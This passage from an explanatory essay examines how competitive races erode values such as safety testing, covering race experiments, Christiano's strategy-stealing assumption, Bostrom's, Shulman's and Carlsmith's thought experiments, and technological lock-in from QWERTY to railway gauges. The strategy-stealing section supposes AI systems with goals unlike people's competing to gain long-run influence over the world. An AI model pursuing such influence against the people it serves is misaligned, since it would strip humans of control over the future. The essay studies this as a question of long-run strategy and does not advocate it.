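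In most of that analysis, the rival's last move best predicted an Unsafe choice. For a player who had just played Safe and was about level, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent. The link is weaker, and narrowly misses statistical significance, in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more aggressive than others throughout.

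The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate changes sign, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Averaged over these situations, race position made little clear difference.

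Even if the effect is real, it is consistent with the theory about close races. Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model estimates how dangerous the winner is likely to be, while Fernández Domingos and Han compare players' choices within a race. In the 2013 model, a trailing team that takes desperate risks adds little danger if the leader is too far ahead to catch. The model also predicts that weak teams take the risks when each team knows only its own capability.

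The experiment couldn't show whether close races are the most dangerous, since every pair started even and under the same rules. Setbacks also harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster in the 2013 model harms everyone. A better test would give one player a random head start of zero, one or three steps, make disasters harm both players, and record how safely the winners played. If the winners of even races played more safely than the winners of races with a head start, that would be evidence against the theory.

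For the two firms, copying matters more than race position. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model of the experiment in which some players copy their rival's last move. If two copiers both start with Safe, they stay Safe for the whole race, and if both start with Unsafe, they never switch to Safe. The two pairs follow the same rule and differ only in their first moves. When the model includes little random behaviour, copiers who start Unsafe do best at a maximum risk of 60 per cent, and copiers who start Safe do best at 90 per cent.

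Copying could in principle bring a value back if one firm resumed testing and its rival followed, but it is less clear whether people would do this outside the model. The researchers warn that their analysis can't show that one player's move caused the next, and real firms would be risking far more than a £2 prize.

### When a further advantage is worth little

A value can return without an agreement if getting ahead matters less. In the invented game, the test was worth 2 and the advantage from being the only firm to skip it was worth 3. If that advantage fell to 1, a firm that resumed testing by itself would go from 0 to 1. Its rival would then get 2 by testing and 1 by not testing, so it would resume too. Neither firm would need to inspect the other.

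If the advantage rose to 6, even a joint agreement would be harder to keep. The firms would need a d of at least 0.67 if cheating was discovered after one year, 0.87 if it took three years and 0.92 if it took five.

Dafoe uses the term "strategic gradient" for how much strategic value a rival gains from each further advance. He uses the example of the 300th warhead to argue that this gradient flattens once a country is sure it can retaliate, and he adds that decades of later innovation have largely left mutual deterrence intact. As evidence, he wrote in 2022 that China had kept its arsenal below 300 warheads for nearly six decades.

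China's recent nuclear build-up weakens this example. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had at least 600 warheads in January 2025 and had been adding about 100 a year since 2023. Chinese leaders may have stopped trusting a small arsenal to survive an attack and get past American missile defences. If so, Dafoe's reasoning still holds in a weaker form, because a rival's new technology can make a flat gradient steep again. But if China is building warheads for status or for leverage over its neighbours, secure retaliation was never the whole reason for its restraint.

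The other nuclear powers are a problem for the argument too. Dafoe notes that the world still has thousands of warheads and has been unable to cut them to the low hundreds. Rivals can evidently keep weapons that add little to their security, so a flat gradient means they give up less by showing restraint but doesn't ensure that any of them will.

Dafoe thinks the gradient may stay steep for AI, but it might flatten for the two firms once customers no longer care who sells the newest machine. A month's delay would then do a firm little harm, and either one could bring back the test on its own if it still had the laboratory.

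## Giving up a value to win, and restoring it afterwards

A firm that can't afford to resume its safety test while it is level with its rival can instead keep skipping the test until it wins, then spend its profits on testing every machine it makes. This plan requires no agreement or inspectors. Once the rival has gone out of business, the firm can test its machines without losing customers to a competitor.

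### Copying a rival until the contest ends

The best case for the plan rests on the strategy-stealing assumption, which takes its name from an argument in the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who makes it. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could put a mark anywhere and then follow the same method as if playing second. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so no such method exists for the second player. The argument works even if nobody knows what the method would be, because either player can do whatever the other can.

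Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies this idea to a future in which people compete with AI systems that don't share their goals. He assumes that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible" influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for, as they can with money but not with a factory that can make only paperclips.

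Suppose these AI systems control 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. People could form 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems, and each group could copy whatever the systems do. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI systems, so people would keep 99 per cent of the influence. Christiano takes this argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor. An AI that wants paperclips and a group that wants happy lives both need money, computers and allies, so they can behave identically until the contest is over.

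Christiano doesn't claim that the assumption is true, and he lists many ways it could fail. In the comments on his post, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested treating the assumption as a goal, something researchers should try to make true. Christiano agreed that the goal deserved its own name.

### Whether a good life can wait

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes a future in which the plan would be badly needed. Minds run on computers and can copy themselves. Some, which Bostrom calls eudaemonic, spend part of their resources on humour, love, games, art and friendship. Others spend everything on multiplying. The second kind grows faster, so it eventually dominates, even if nearly every mind began as the first kind. In another of his scenarios, minds hand over one mental task after another to cheaper specialised programs, until the economy is still productive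 but nobody in it is conscious.

In 2012 Carl Shulman gave a reason for optimism in response to a related worry from the economist Robin Hanson, that colonists racing through space would burn most of its resources to travel slightly faster. Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start spreading through an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy people, and the Locusts only want to expand. He argued that the Eudaimonians could travel almost exactly as fast as the Locusts, because they could put off creating happy lives until they had reached the most distant galaxies available.

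The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions about what to do after the race. A probe already needs star charts and extensive engineering knowledge, so Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might add a billionth to its data and slow it by a trillionth. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, a smaller effect than that of chance collisions with meteorites.

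Bostrom and Shulman can agree that an agent loses ground if it spends resources on a good life while its rivals spend only on growth. They disagree about whether an agent who cares about a good life must spend on it during the contest. Bostrom's eudaemonic minds must, because they value how they live from day to day. Shulman's Eudaimonians value lives they can create later, so they can wait.

Setting a value aside until the contest is won works only if the contest ends. The careful firm that kept testing while its rival grew faster was down to a third of their combined business after 25 years. If it had skipped its tests for those 25 years, it would have had half. But if the rival was still competing when the firm resumed testing, the firm would again grow more slowly, and in another 25 years it would be down to a third. Shulman expects an end because the expansion of the universe limits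 how many galaxies the colonists can reach. Few races on Earth have such a clear limit, and he concedes that any speed penalty would be too much if room were unlimited.

The value must also be one that people can postpone. Happiness in a distant galaxy can begin a billion years late and still be worth having. The firm can resume safety testing in the 26th year, but that won't help the people whom untested machines injured in the first 25.

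### Rivals who don't want a deal

Carlsmith's distinction between negative-sum dynamics and failures of strategy stealing shows when a careful agent needs to give up a value and restore it later. Colonists who burn galaxies for fuel are in a negative-sum contest if they would all prefer to travel more slowly and keep the galaxies. Even an AI that wants only paperclips would prefer this, because a burnt galaxy yields no paperclips. Everyone would gain from an agreement to slow down, and Carlsmith hopes that better technology will make such agreements easier to enforce.

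His main example of a rival that can't be persuaded is again the locust, an agent that values only growth and consumption. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Other civilisations have nothing to offer it in a treaty, because it has no other use for the galaxy. A civilisation that wants to use the galaxy can't copy the locusts without destroying it.

In the invented game between the two firms, each firm valued the test at 2, so both gained 2 by resuming it together. If one firm's owners are indifferent to injuries, they gain nothing from resuming together, but they might still agree to it for a payment of 1, which the careful firm could afford. If the owners instead enjoy racing without restraint and would count a joint return to testing as a loss of 3, they would demand a payment of more than 3. The careful firm would pay at most 2, so no deal is possible, however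 well the firms can monitor each other.

Carlsmith admits that his test is a little unfair, because he can pick a rival with any imaginable values, and some rival will have an advantage over almost anyone. So the example matters only if something like a locust is likely to arise, and it matters less if whoever reaches a galaxy first can defend it with few resources. One reader of the talk thought such a defence was about 80 per cent likely to be possible, and put the expected loss from leaving locusts alone at about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of how confidently people make such claims about wars in space.

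### Other reasons copying fails

Carlsmith's other examples involve rivals less strange than a locust. An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal can't copy a rival that does all three. Postponing the refusal doesn't help, because someone who lies for ten years in order to be honest afterwards has still broken the rule against lying.

The winning strategy may itself do the harm a good agent wants to prevent. If forced labour is the winning strategy, an agent that copies it becomes an enslaver. People often reply that free societies have competed well so far, but Carlsmith answers that about a hundred years of success is thin evidence about all possible political systems.

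Agents that care about people also have to protect them from poisoned air and disease, which a rival made only of machines can ignore. Agents that don't care about value drift save money as well. A founder who wants her successors to share her principles has to select, train and supervise them, but a rival who doesn't mind what his successors want can promote whoever makes the most money.

Copying can fail even when both sides have the same options. Suppose two firms can each launch an untested machine now, with a 60 per cent chance that it works and a 40 per cent chance that it ruins everyone. If both wait, the machine will be safe and each firm will have an even chance of finishing first. Both value their own success at 10 and a disaster at 0. The careful firm values its rival's success at 7, because the machine would still do some good, but the careless firm cares only about its own success.

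The careless firm will launch if it gets the chance, since launching is worth 6 to it (60 per cent of 10) and waiting is worth 5. If the careful firm moves first, it has these options:

| Careful firm's choice | What follows | Value to the careful firm |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 60% chance that its machine works | 6.0 |
| Wait | Its rival launches, with a 60% chance of success | 4.2 |
| Withdraw | Its rival has no need to hurry and succeeds safely | 7.0 |

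The careful firm withdraws, and the careless one wins unopposed. Taylor's symmetry argument doesn't cover this case because it assumes that one side's loss is the other's gain, whereas here both can lose at once.

People may also be unable to copy a strategy they don't understand. They could ask their own AI systems to copy it for them, but Wei Dai objected that a system that respects its user's mistakes will lose to an unconstrained one. Christiano replied that users could tell the system to acquire flexible influence and keep them in control of it, rather than give it an order as narrow as starting a car company. Wei Dai suspected him of relying on users' narrow wishes to show that the system would be safe and on their broad ones to show that it could compete. Christiano answered that he had always meant what people would want on reflection. This is difficult in practice because a firm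 under pressure has to act on what its managers want today.

Christiano also thought that more patient AI systems, which care more than people do about the distant future, would gain only a one-time advantage. Wei Dai replied that people could still lose much of what the universe has to offer. The loss depends on how much influence each side starts with. If people devote a tenth of their resources to the long run and the AI systems devote all of theirs, people's share of long-run influence falls from 99 per cent to about 91, or from 50 per cent to about 9 if the two sides start level.

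### Winners who no longer want the value back

Even a firm that copies its rival perfectly and wins will resume testing only if it still wants to. John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* that people first want money for what it buys and then often come to want it for its own sake. In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton described how officials learn to follow rules because the rules serve a purpose, and after a while follow them even where doing so defeats that purpose. A manager who has spent twenty years cutting a month from every schedule may come to believe that good engineering means speed.

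Carlsmith suspects that competition rewards this change. Someone who loves winning may work harder at it than someone who sees it as a regrettable necessity, so competition can gradually push agents towards the locusts' values even if nobody starts out with them.

A firm's leadership can also lose interest in restoring the test without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half of the junior managers want to restore it eventually and the other half don't care. If the indifferent managers are one and a half times as likely to win each promotion, then after four rounds only about 16 per cent of the senior managers want the test back. The firm's promise still stands on paper, but the managers who would have to carry it out were chosen for other qualities.

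The physicist Joseph Rotblat saw how hard it is to stop a project once the original reason for it has gone. He had scruples about building an atomic bomb, but he joined the Los Alamos laboratory in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build one first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up, and he left. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project on grounds of conscience. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that the colleagues who stayed most often cited scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some also hoped that the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan. For them the contest wasn't over, so staying doesn't prove that their values had changed. But Rotblat's departure removed one of the people most likely to argue for stopping.

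### Promises made before the race

A firm that foresees these dangers could bind itself in advance. It would need to define winning, preferably in terms an outsider can check, such as a given market share or a rival's withdrawal. Otherwise its managers can always point to another competitor as a reason to delay restoring the value. It could also set an expiry date on its permission to skip tests, so that managers who want to continue have to win approval again every few years.

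Keeping a small part of the practice alive may be cheaper than it sounds. If testing every machine reduces the careful firm's growth by 3 percentage points a year, testing one in twenty would reduce it by 0.15 points, assuming the expense fell in proportion. After 25 years the firm would be about 3 per cent smaller than if it had tested nothing, but it would still have a laboratory and people who knew how to use it. The true cost would be higher because a laboratory has fixed costs, but a small testing programme is the nearest a firm can come to the light payload on Shulman's probes.

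Enforcing a promise to restore the value is harder. The Roman Republic let its leaders appoint a dictator in an emergency, usually for no more than six months, and for centuries dictators gave up the office on time. They governed alongside a Senate and other magistrates who kept their posts. Sulla took the dictatorship in 82 BC with a loyal army behind him and no time limit, and although he later resigned, Julius Caesar went on to become dictator for life. A firm or state that wins a technology race poses a similar problem. The more complete its victory, the fewer people can hold it to its promise. If the victory is only partial, the rivalry continues, and the winner can still use it as an excuse for not keeping the promise.

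An outside trustee might help if it held something the winner still needed, such as a controlling block of shares. Shulman would instead build the promise to restore the value into the winner itself. When Hanson commented that the Eudaimonians' plan demanded great foresight and self-control, Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that patience. Computers can also compare several copies of an instruction and correct errors, which makes accidental changes far rarer than in living things. This error correction would keep the instructions from drifting, but it would also preserve any mistake they started with.

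A credible promise can also make the race itself less dangerous. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, halving the enmity between two teams could remove the danger entirely. A promise to share the gains and restore the tests could lower enmity between real rivals if they believed it before anyone had won.

### Whether competition can produce the values itself

The plan would matter less if competition tended to produce the values that people want to protect. Some evidence suggests that it can. Human love, loyalty and fairness evolved through competition that nobody designed to produce them. The tens of trillions of cells in a human body work together, although their ancestors once competed as separate organisms, and the immune system makes useful antibodies through competition among cells. Even selfish rivals can gain by cooperating if they expect to meet again, as in the repeated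 game between the firms.

Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. Locusts would still have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would need intelligence, and any mind that can model itself might be conscious. He is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty. He grants that competition may reward cooperation, but points out that this doesn't make anyone kind to the weak. Markets are limited in a similar way because they serve people in proportion to what they can pay.

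In *the past and future of good and evil*, Hanson suggests that weak competition between cultures in recent centuries has let people drift back to the habits and attitudes of foragers. Wealth, health and peace have made them more willing to indulge those preferences. He includes among these the belief that a community must restrain dangerous competition to protect its shared values.

Hanson is much more comfortable with competition than Carlsmith is, but his account of history makes the plan to give up a value and restore it later look riskier. If modern values spread because competitive pressure was low, a long race could erode them before anyone could restore them. Dafoe attributes their spread in the same centuries to competition that happened to reward educated, free workers. He and Hanson disagree about how strong the competition was, but on either account a new race could end the conditions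 that let these values flourish.

The evolutionary evidence also has a gap, because cooperation arose mostly among creatures that could help or hurt one another and has done little for those that could do neither. Humans, for example, built factory farms even though they evolved to love their children and be loyal to their neighbours.

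## How increasing returns fix a technology in place

Untested machines can go on outselling tested ones for decades after the race between the two firms ends, even if buyers come to want tested machines. Suppose that during the race both firms left out the hatch that would let an outside tester reach the working parts, because a sealed machine took a month less to build. Ten years later nobody is in a hurry, but repairers have learned to mend sealed machines and suppliers make parts for them, so anyone who orders a machine with a hatch will struggle to keep it running.

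A technology has increasing returns when it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Increasing returns can keep the sealed machine dominant after the reason for sealing it is gone.

### Where increasing returns come from

People learn by using a technology, which helps them build a better version. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once engineers had experience flying them. Making more machines also lowers the cost of each one by spreading the factory's fixed costs. Some technologies, such as telephones, also become more valuable as more people use them.

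Complementary equipment also ties people to a technology, because each replacement part has to fit the parts already in use. A railway that replaces worn wheels has to buy ones that fit its track, and when the track wears out, it has to lay new track that fits the wheels. The width between the rails therefore stays the same even after all the original equipment has been replaced. Puffert notes that railways no longer use any track or rolling stock from the early nineteenth century, so the durability of equipment alone can't explain why a technology lasts for centuries.

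Expectations can add to these advantages or substitute for them. The economic historian Paul David (1985) points out in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that a system may beat its rivals merely because buyers expect it to.

Not every technology has increasing returns. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best sites for dams, so other sources of electricity can compete with it indefinitely.

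### Two machines and a queue of buyers

Arthur's model has two technologies and two types of adopter with opposite tastes. Adopters arrive in random order, and each takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. They can't wait, and they look only at how many people have chosen each technology so far. Nobody owns either technology or sets its price.

Suppose technology A is an open machine, with a hatch for testers, and technology B is a sealed one. Half the buyers are careful and half are in a hurry. Before any machines are sold, an open machine is worth 4 more than a sealed one to a careful buyer and 4 less to a hurried buyer. Each sale adds 0.5 to what the next machine of that type is worth to any buyer.

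While sales are close, buyers follow their own tastes, so the lead of one machine over the other rises or falls by one with each sale, as unpredictably as a coin toss. But once sealed machines are 8 ahead, their popularity is worth 4, which cancels a careful buyer's preference for open ones. If indifferent buyers follow the majority, every later buyer chooses a sealed machine and the lead keeps growing. The reverse happens if open machines get 8 ahead. Mathematicians call this a random walk with absorbing barriers.

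Between the barriers, the next sale is equally likely to raise or lower the open machines' lead by one, so their chance of taking over is the average of their chances at a lead one higher and one lower. That chance therefore rises in equal steps, from zero when they are 8 behind to 100 per cent when they are 8 ahead. At a lead of 4, they are 12 of the 16 steps up from the lower barrier, so their chance is 75 per cent.

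| Position | Chance that open machines take over | Subsidy a careful buyer needs to choose one |
|---|---|---|
| Open machines 4 ahead | 75% | None |
| Level | 50% | None |
| Sealed machines 4 ahead | 25% | None |
| Sealed machines 8 ahead | 0% | A token amount |
| Sealed machines 20 ahead | 0% | 6 |
| Sealed machines 100 ahead | 0% | 46 |

The last figure is the value of the sealed machine's lead, 50, minus the careful buyer's preference of 4. If the machines start level, one reaches a barrier after an average of 64 buyers. After that, the market can't return to a position where either machine might win, so it no longer meets the ergodic theorem's condition that every state can lead to every other.

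A race can have a large effect even if it changes only some buyers' preferences. If 60 per cent of buyers are in a hurry instead of 50, the formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the open machine about a 4 per cent chance of winning from a level start.

### After the hurry has passed

Arthur thought that in the most common real case, unlike in this contest, people adopt a technology because it suits existing conditions, and that by the time those conditions change, users and their equipment have adapted to it.

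To see this in the example, suppose every buyer is in a hurry during the race and careful afterwards, and all sales during the race are of sealed machines. If the race ends after seven sales, the sealed machines' lead is worth 3.5. This is less than the careful buyers' preference for open machines, so all later buyers choose open machines. If the race ends after eight sales, all later buyers choose sealed machines, even though none of them would have done so if no machines had been sold before.

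A single sale is unlikely to decide a real market. Arthur expected that if buyers differed in how strongly they preferred each technology, the sharp barriers would become gradual slopes. He also noted that two technologies can share a market if further adoption stops adding benefits. If popularity stopped adding value after the first six sales of each machine, it could never add more than 3 to a machine's value, and careful buyers would always choose open machines.

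Changing the outcome also costs more the later it is attempted. Suppose a government pays each buyer just enough to choose an open machine, and continues until open machines are 8 ahead. In the original example, with equal numbers of both types of buyer, this costs about 9 on average if the two machines start level. If sealed machines are already 100 ahead, it costs about 2,540, spread over 108 buyers. If the programme stops too soon, the sealed machine remains dominant.

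Early intervention costs little, but officials have to guess which technology will be better after years of development. Arthur cites the dispute over solar subsidies to show how hard this is. Foresight among buyers doesn't necessarily help either. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) finds that rational expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in more likely. In the example, a careful buyer who expects sealed machines to take over might buy one well before they are 8 ahead.

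### The keyboard

Economists have argued about this mechanism mainly through the typewriter keyboard, though typing speed is not a value in the sense used here. In David's account, Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the alphabetically ordered keys of his early machine to stop its typebars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and completed the layout now called QWERTY. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines.

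Other inventors soon built typewriters without typebars, which didn't need a layout that kept typebars apart. Some had a keyboard called the Ideal, whose home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet the industry was adopting QWERTY just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer it as well.

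David attributes QWERTY's lock-in to touch typing, which teachers developed in the late 1880s on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew the layout, and typists learned it because offices had the machines. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists would have had to retrain, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining because a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

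David concluded that the industry had settled too early on the wrong system. To show it was the wrong one, he cited the rival keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. The US Navy had reported that typists retrained on it made up the cost of retraining within ten days of returning to full-time work, and Apple advertised it as 20 to 40 per cent faster.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis tracked down the Navy's report and described it in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). The Navy gave 14 typists 83 hours of training on Dvorak keyboards, and their speed rose by 75 per cent. Another 18 typists retrained on QWERTY and improved by 28 per cent. But the report measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's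 measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was also the Navy's leading expert on such studies and, by one account, ran the experiment himself.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. The ergonomic studies they cited found an advantage of roughly 2 to 6 per cent for Dvorak's layout. Puffert reports a higher estimate, about 10 per cent, from Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics.

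This rebuttal greatly weakens the claim that typists are stuck with a bad keyboard, but it doesn't explain how QWERTY first became standard. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about typing schools. They argued that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but didn't show that any manufacturers did. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient solutions to the problems of their time and place. Even if Kay is right that QWERTY was a good solution to jamming typebars, it could have remained in use after jamming was no longer a problem.

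Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case in their experiments of people staying with an inferior product. This is a reason to doubt that lock-in is easy to produce, although laboratory experiments can't readily reproduce decades of training and investment.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Part of the dispute over lock-in was about what counts as a mistake. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when someone happens to part his hair on the left and keeps doing so for life. In the second, people regret a choice but could not have known better when they made it. In the third, people knew that a feasible alternative was better and still failed to take it, either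 at the time or later.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two kinds of path dependence are common but doubt that the third is. If everyone would gain from a better technology, somebody can usually profit by arranging the change. In one version of Arthur's model, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from one technology and 4 from another, but the second improves three times as fast as people adopt it and would be better after 30 adoptions. Arthur's adopters all choose the first technology, so they never discover that the second would become better. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an owner of the second technology could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later.

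That remedy is less promising for many of the values that races threaten. The maker of an open machine can recover its early losses if later buyers will pay for the hatch, but if the hatch mainly protects passers-by, the maker can't charge anyone for most of the benefit. Competitors also often know what they are giving up, so their choices can't be excused as second-degree mistakes, which people make out of ignorance.

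Liebowitz and Margolis could still reply that the firms had no feasible alternative, because getting everyone to agree on one would have cost more than it was worth. Britain's small coal wagons show how much that cost can matter. Research described by Puffert found that larger, modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. But collieries and other traders owned many of the old wagons, and the law required railways to either carry them or compensate the owners. The railways would also have saved little until most of the small wagons were gone. The problem lasted until the government nationalised the coal and railway industries after the Second World War, and was then quickly remedied.

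Agreement was costly partly because of rules that the government could change. Whether the wagons are a third-degree case depends on whether the benefits exceeded the cost of changing those rules, which the research didn't establish. For someone who wants to restore a lost value, the classification matters less than knowing which costs prevent that and who could lower them.

### Reactors and railways

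Nuclear power is closer to a technology race than the typewriter is. Most civilian reactors use a "light-water" design, which engineers adapted from nuclear submarine reactors. According to a 1990 study by Robin Cowan that Puffert summarises, governments rushed the design into use during the Cold War because they cared more about the political value of showing peaceful uses for nuclear technology than about finding the most efficient reactor. Engineers then gained so much experience with it that it remained the sensible choice for new plants.

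Cowan argues that other reactor designs might have proved superior if they had been developed as much as the dominant one. This is hard to test because nobody developed them that far. His claim is also about the designs' overall merit, so it isn't direct evidence that the world would have had a safer reactor without the Cold War. It does suggest that a few years of hurried development can set an industry's direction for decades.

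The evidence from railways is stronger because different regions made different choices. Engineers have usually favoured a track wider than George Stephenson's 4 feet 8½ inches. His rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway proposed 5 feet 6 inches. That railway opened in 1830 and became a model for many others. By the 1870s, six gauges were common in North America. Later lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined, so the first choice in a region usually set the gauge for later lines there.

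North American railways later settled on a single gauge through mergers and cooperation. Spain kept its own gauge after conversion was estimated to cost $5 billion. Wherever a region has settled on one gauge, it has been one of the earliest gauges. Standardization removed the cost of having different gauges but did not bring in the wider track that engineers preferred.

### How much depends on early accidents

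In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe said that claims of technological path dependence are "probably overstated". He thinks that a technology's costs and benefits usually matter more than who invested first, though people sometimes argue that electric cars or solar power could have succeeded much earlier with more investment. His example from AI is that researchers had the main ideas for training neural networks long before computing became cheap enough to make them useful.

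Arthur's favourite counterexample was the steam car. He thought petrol engines gained a small, temporary lead in the United States between 1896 and 1898, and that steam might have been the better choice with equal development. Comparing countries is one way to judge between these accounts. If early accidents decide the outcome, similar countries should often end up with different technologies, as they did with railway gauges. Petrol cars took over almost everywhere, which fits Dafoe's view better, although countries bought each other's cars, so their outcomes were hardly independent.

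Dafoe still accepts that expertise and sunk investments make it harder to change course, and he advises people to consider this before making large investments in new infrastructure. His doubts about lock-in matter for restoration. If sealed machines took over because they served most buyers better, rather than because of lock-in, an early subsidy for open machines would only have delayed the result.

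Competition can also break a lock-in that had protected a value. Dafoe cites the historian Thomas Hughes, who argued that small local power plants suited Britain's idea of democracy because local people controlled them. Britain kept the plants until they became too expensive, then moved to a national grid. The equipment already in place preserved local control until the pressure for efficiency grew too strong.

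### How technological lock-in ends

A better technology can replace the dominant one, as Windows replaced DOS on personal computers, but it usually has to be much better or work with what people already own. In the example where sealed machines are 100 ahead, a careful buyer would choose an open machine only if its own merits were worth more than 50, rather than 4. Windows could replace DOS more easily because it ran on the hardware DOS users already had, whereas switching to Apple's Macintosh meant throwing much of that hardware out.

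A new technology restores a lost value only if it includes that value. If the firms replace the sealed machine with a new kind of machine that is also sealed, the old lock-in ends but outsiders still can't test anything. However, neither version of the new machine has an established base of users, so supporters of the hatch can influence the outcome for something like 9 instead of 2,540 if they are ready in time.

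An adapter connects a minority technology to the dominant one, so people can switch without losing the benefits of the larger network. For example, an adapter might let open machines use parts made for sealed ones. If 100 buyers have chosen sealed machines and none has chosen an open one, the adapter has to pass on more than 92 per cent of the benefit of those sales before a careful buyer will choose an open machine. After 1,000 sales it has to pass on more than 99 per cent, so even a good adapter may not be enough if it is introduced late.

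A converter between two technologies must also address what keeps people on the old one. In the 1980s, Apple built a switch into its IIc computer that instantly changed the keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak. Typists who knew only QWERTY still had to learn Dvorak, and Paul David doubted that many people would use the switch.

Users can also change together. Suppose 100 people own sealed machines, an open machine would now be worth 4 more to each of them, and converting a machine costs 3. An owner who converts alone gains 4 from the open design but pays 3 and loses about 50 in parts and repairs. If all 100 convert together, each gains 1. The webpage *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes staying with the old technology as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing alone, even though everyone might gain by changing together. But if conversion costs 5, the owners are better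 off keeping their sealed machines, however well they cooperate.

Once everyone has converted, an owner who went back to a sealed machine would lose the same advantages in parts and repairs. In the earlier two-firm game, each firm gained by dropping the test if the other kept it, so an agreement needed continual inspection. A new technical standard can hold without inspectors if nobody would gain more from breaking it than they would lose in compatibility.

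Sometimes people have to change because the dominant technology stops working. Farmers who want to control pests with predatory insects often can't do so alone, because chemicals drift over from neighbouring fields and kill the insects. Puffert reports that new pests and resistance to pesticides have sometimes disrupted these local patterns of pesticide use. Such failures can reopen the choice without prior agreement, but may do so only after years of damage.

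### Which values are exposed

A value is most vulnerable to this kind of lock-in when people can keep it only by using equipment or standards compatible with other people's. Privacy is one example, because sending an encrypted message requires a recipient whose system can decrypt it. Another is the ability to inspect or repair a machine, if that ability depends on a common design. Local control of electricity is also vulnerable once factories and households rely on a national grid.

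The danger of losing a value grows if people notice the loss only after a standard has spread, or if protecting the value would mainly benefit people who didn't choose the technology. Privacy can be vulnerable for both reasons. A system that records what its users do may seem harmless until it has millions of users, and it may also record people who never chose to use it.

Other values depend much less on what equipment everyone else has. An army can spare its prisoners whatever rifles it carries, and a firm can shorten its workers' hours without persuading its competitors' suppliers to change their parts. The two firms' original safety test was like this while the machines still had hatches. Either firm could have resumed it without a redesign, though it would have lost a month. After both had sealed their machines, a firm that wanted to test again needed a new design and buyers willing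 to give up the parts and repairers for the old one.

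## Institutions and interests that outlast the rivalry

Suppose a government wanted its two firms to beat a foreign competitor, so it opened an office that exempts new machines from safety testing. The competitor has since gone out of business, but the office still employs 200 people, and 20 consultancies each earn $1 million a year preparing applications for exemptions. If these fees raise prices by $2 for each of 10 million buyers, the buyers together lose as much as the consultancies earn. A consultancy could sensibly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars defending the office, while no buyer would spend more than $2 to close it.

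These defenders may not have opposed testing during the race, but their jobs and contracts gave them a reason to oppose it later. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) counts people and organisations with such a stake among the obstacles to reversing an early choice.

Judges can also prolong an emergency practice by treating it as a precedent. In 1953 the US Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three men who died in it. The justices did not read the report but accepted that it contained military secrets. Decades later the families obtained a copy, which described poor maintenance and contained little that looked secret. The historian Alex Wellerstein calls the episode a fraud in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of his book on nuclear secrecy. A federal appeals court had rejected that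 view in 2005, and the government still relies on the precedent to keep evidence out of court.

### Why politics is harder to reverse than a market

In Arthur's model, a buyer could leave the dominant technology if a much better one appeared, but a citizen can't switch to a different law. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Paul Pierson (2000) argues that politics is especially prone to increasing returns and that their effects are harder to undo in politics than in markets.

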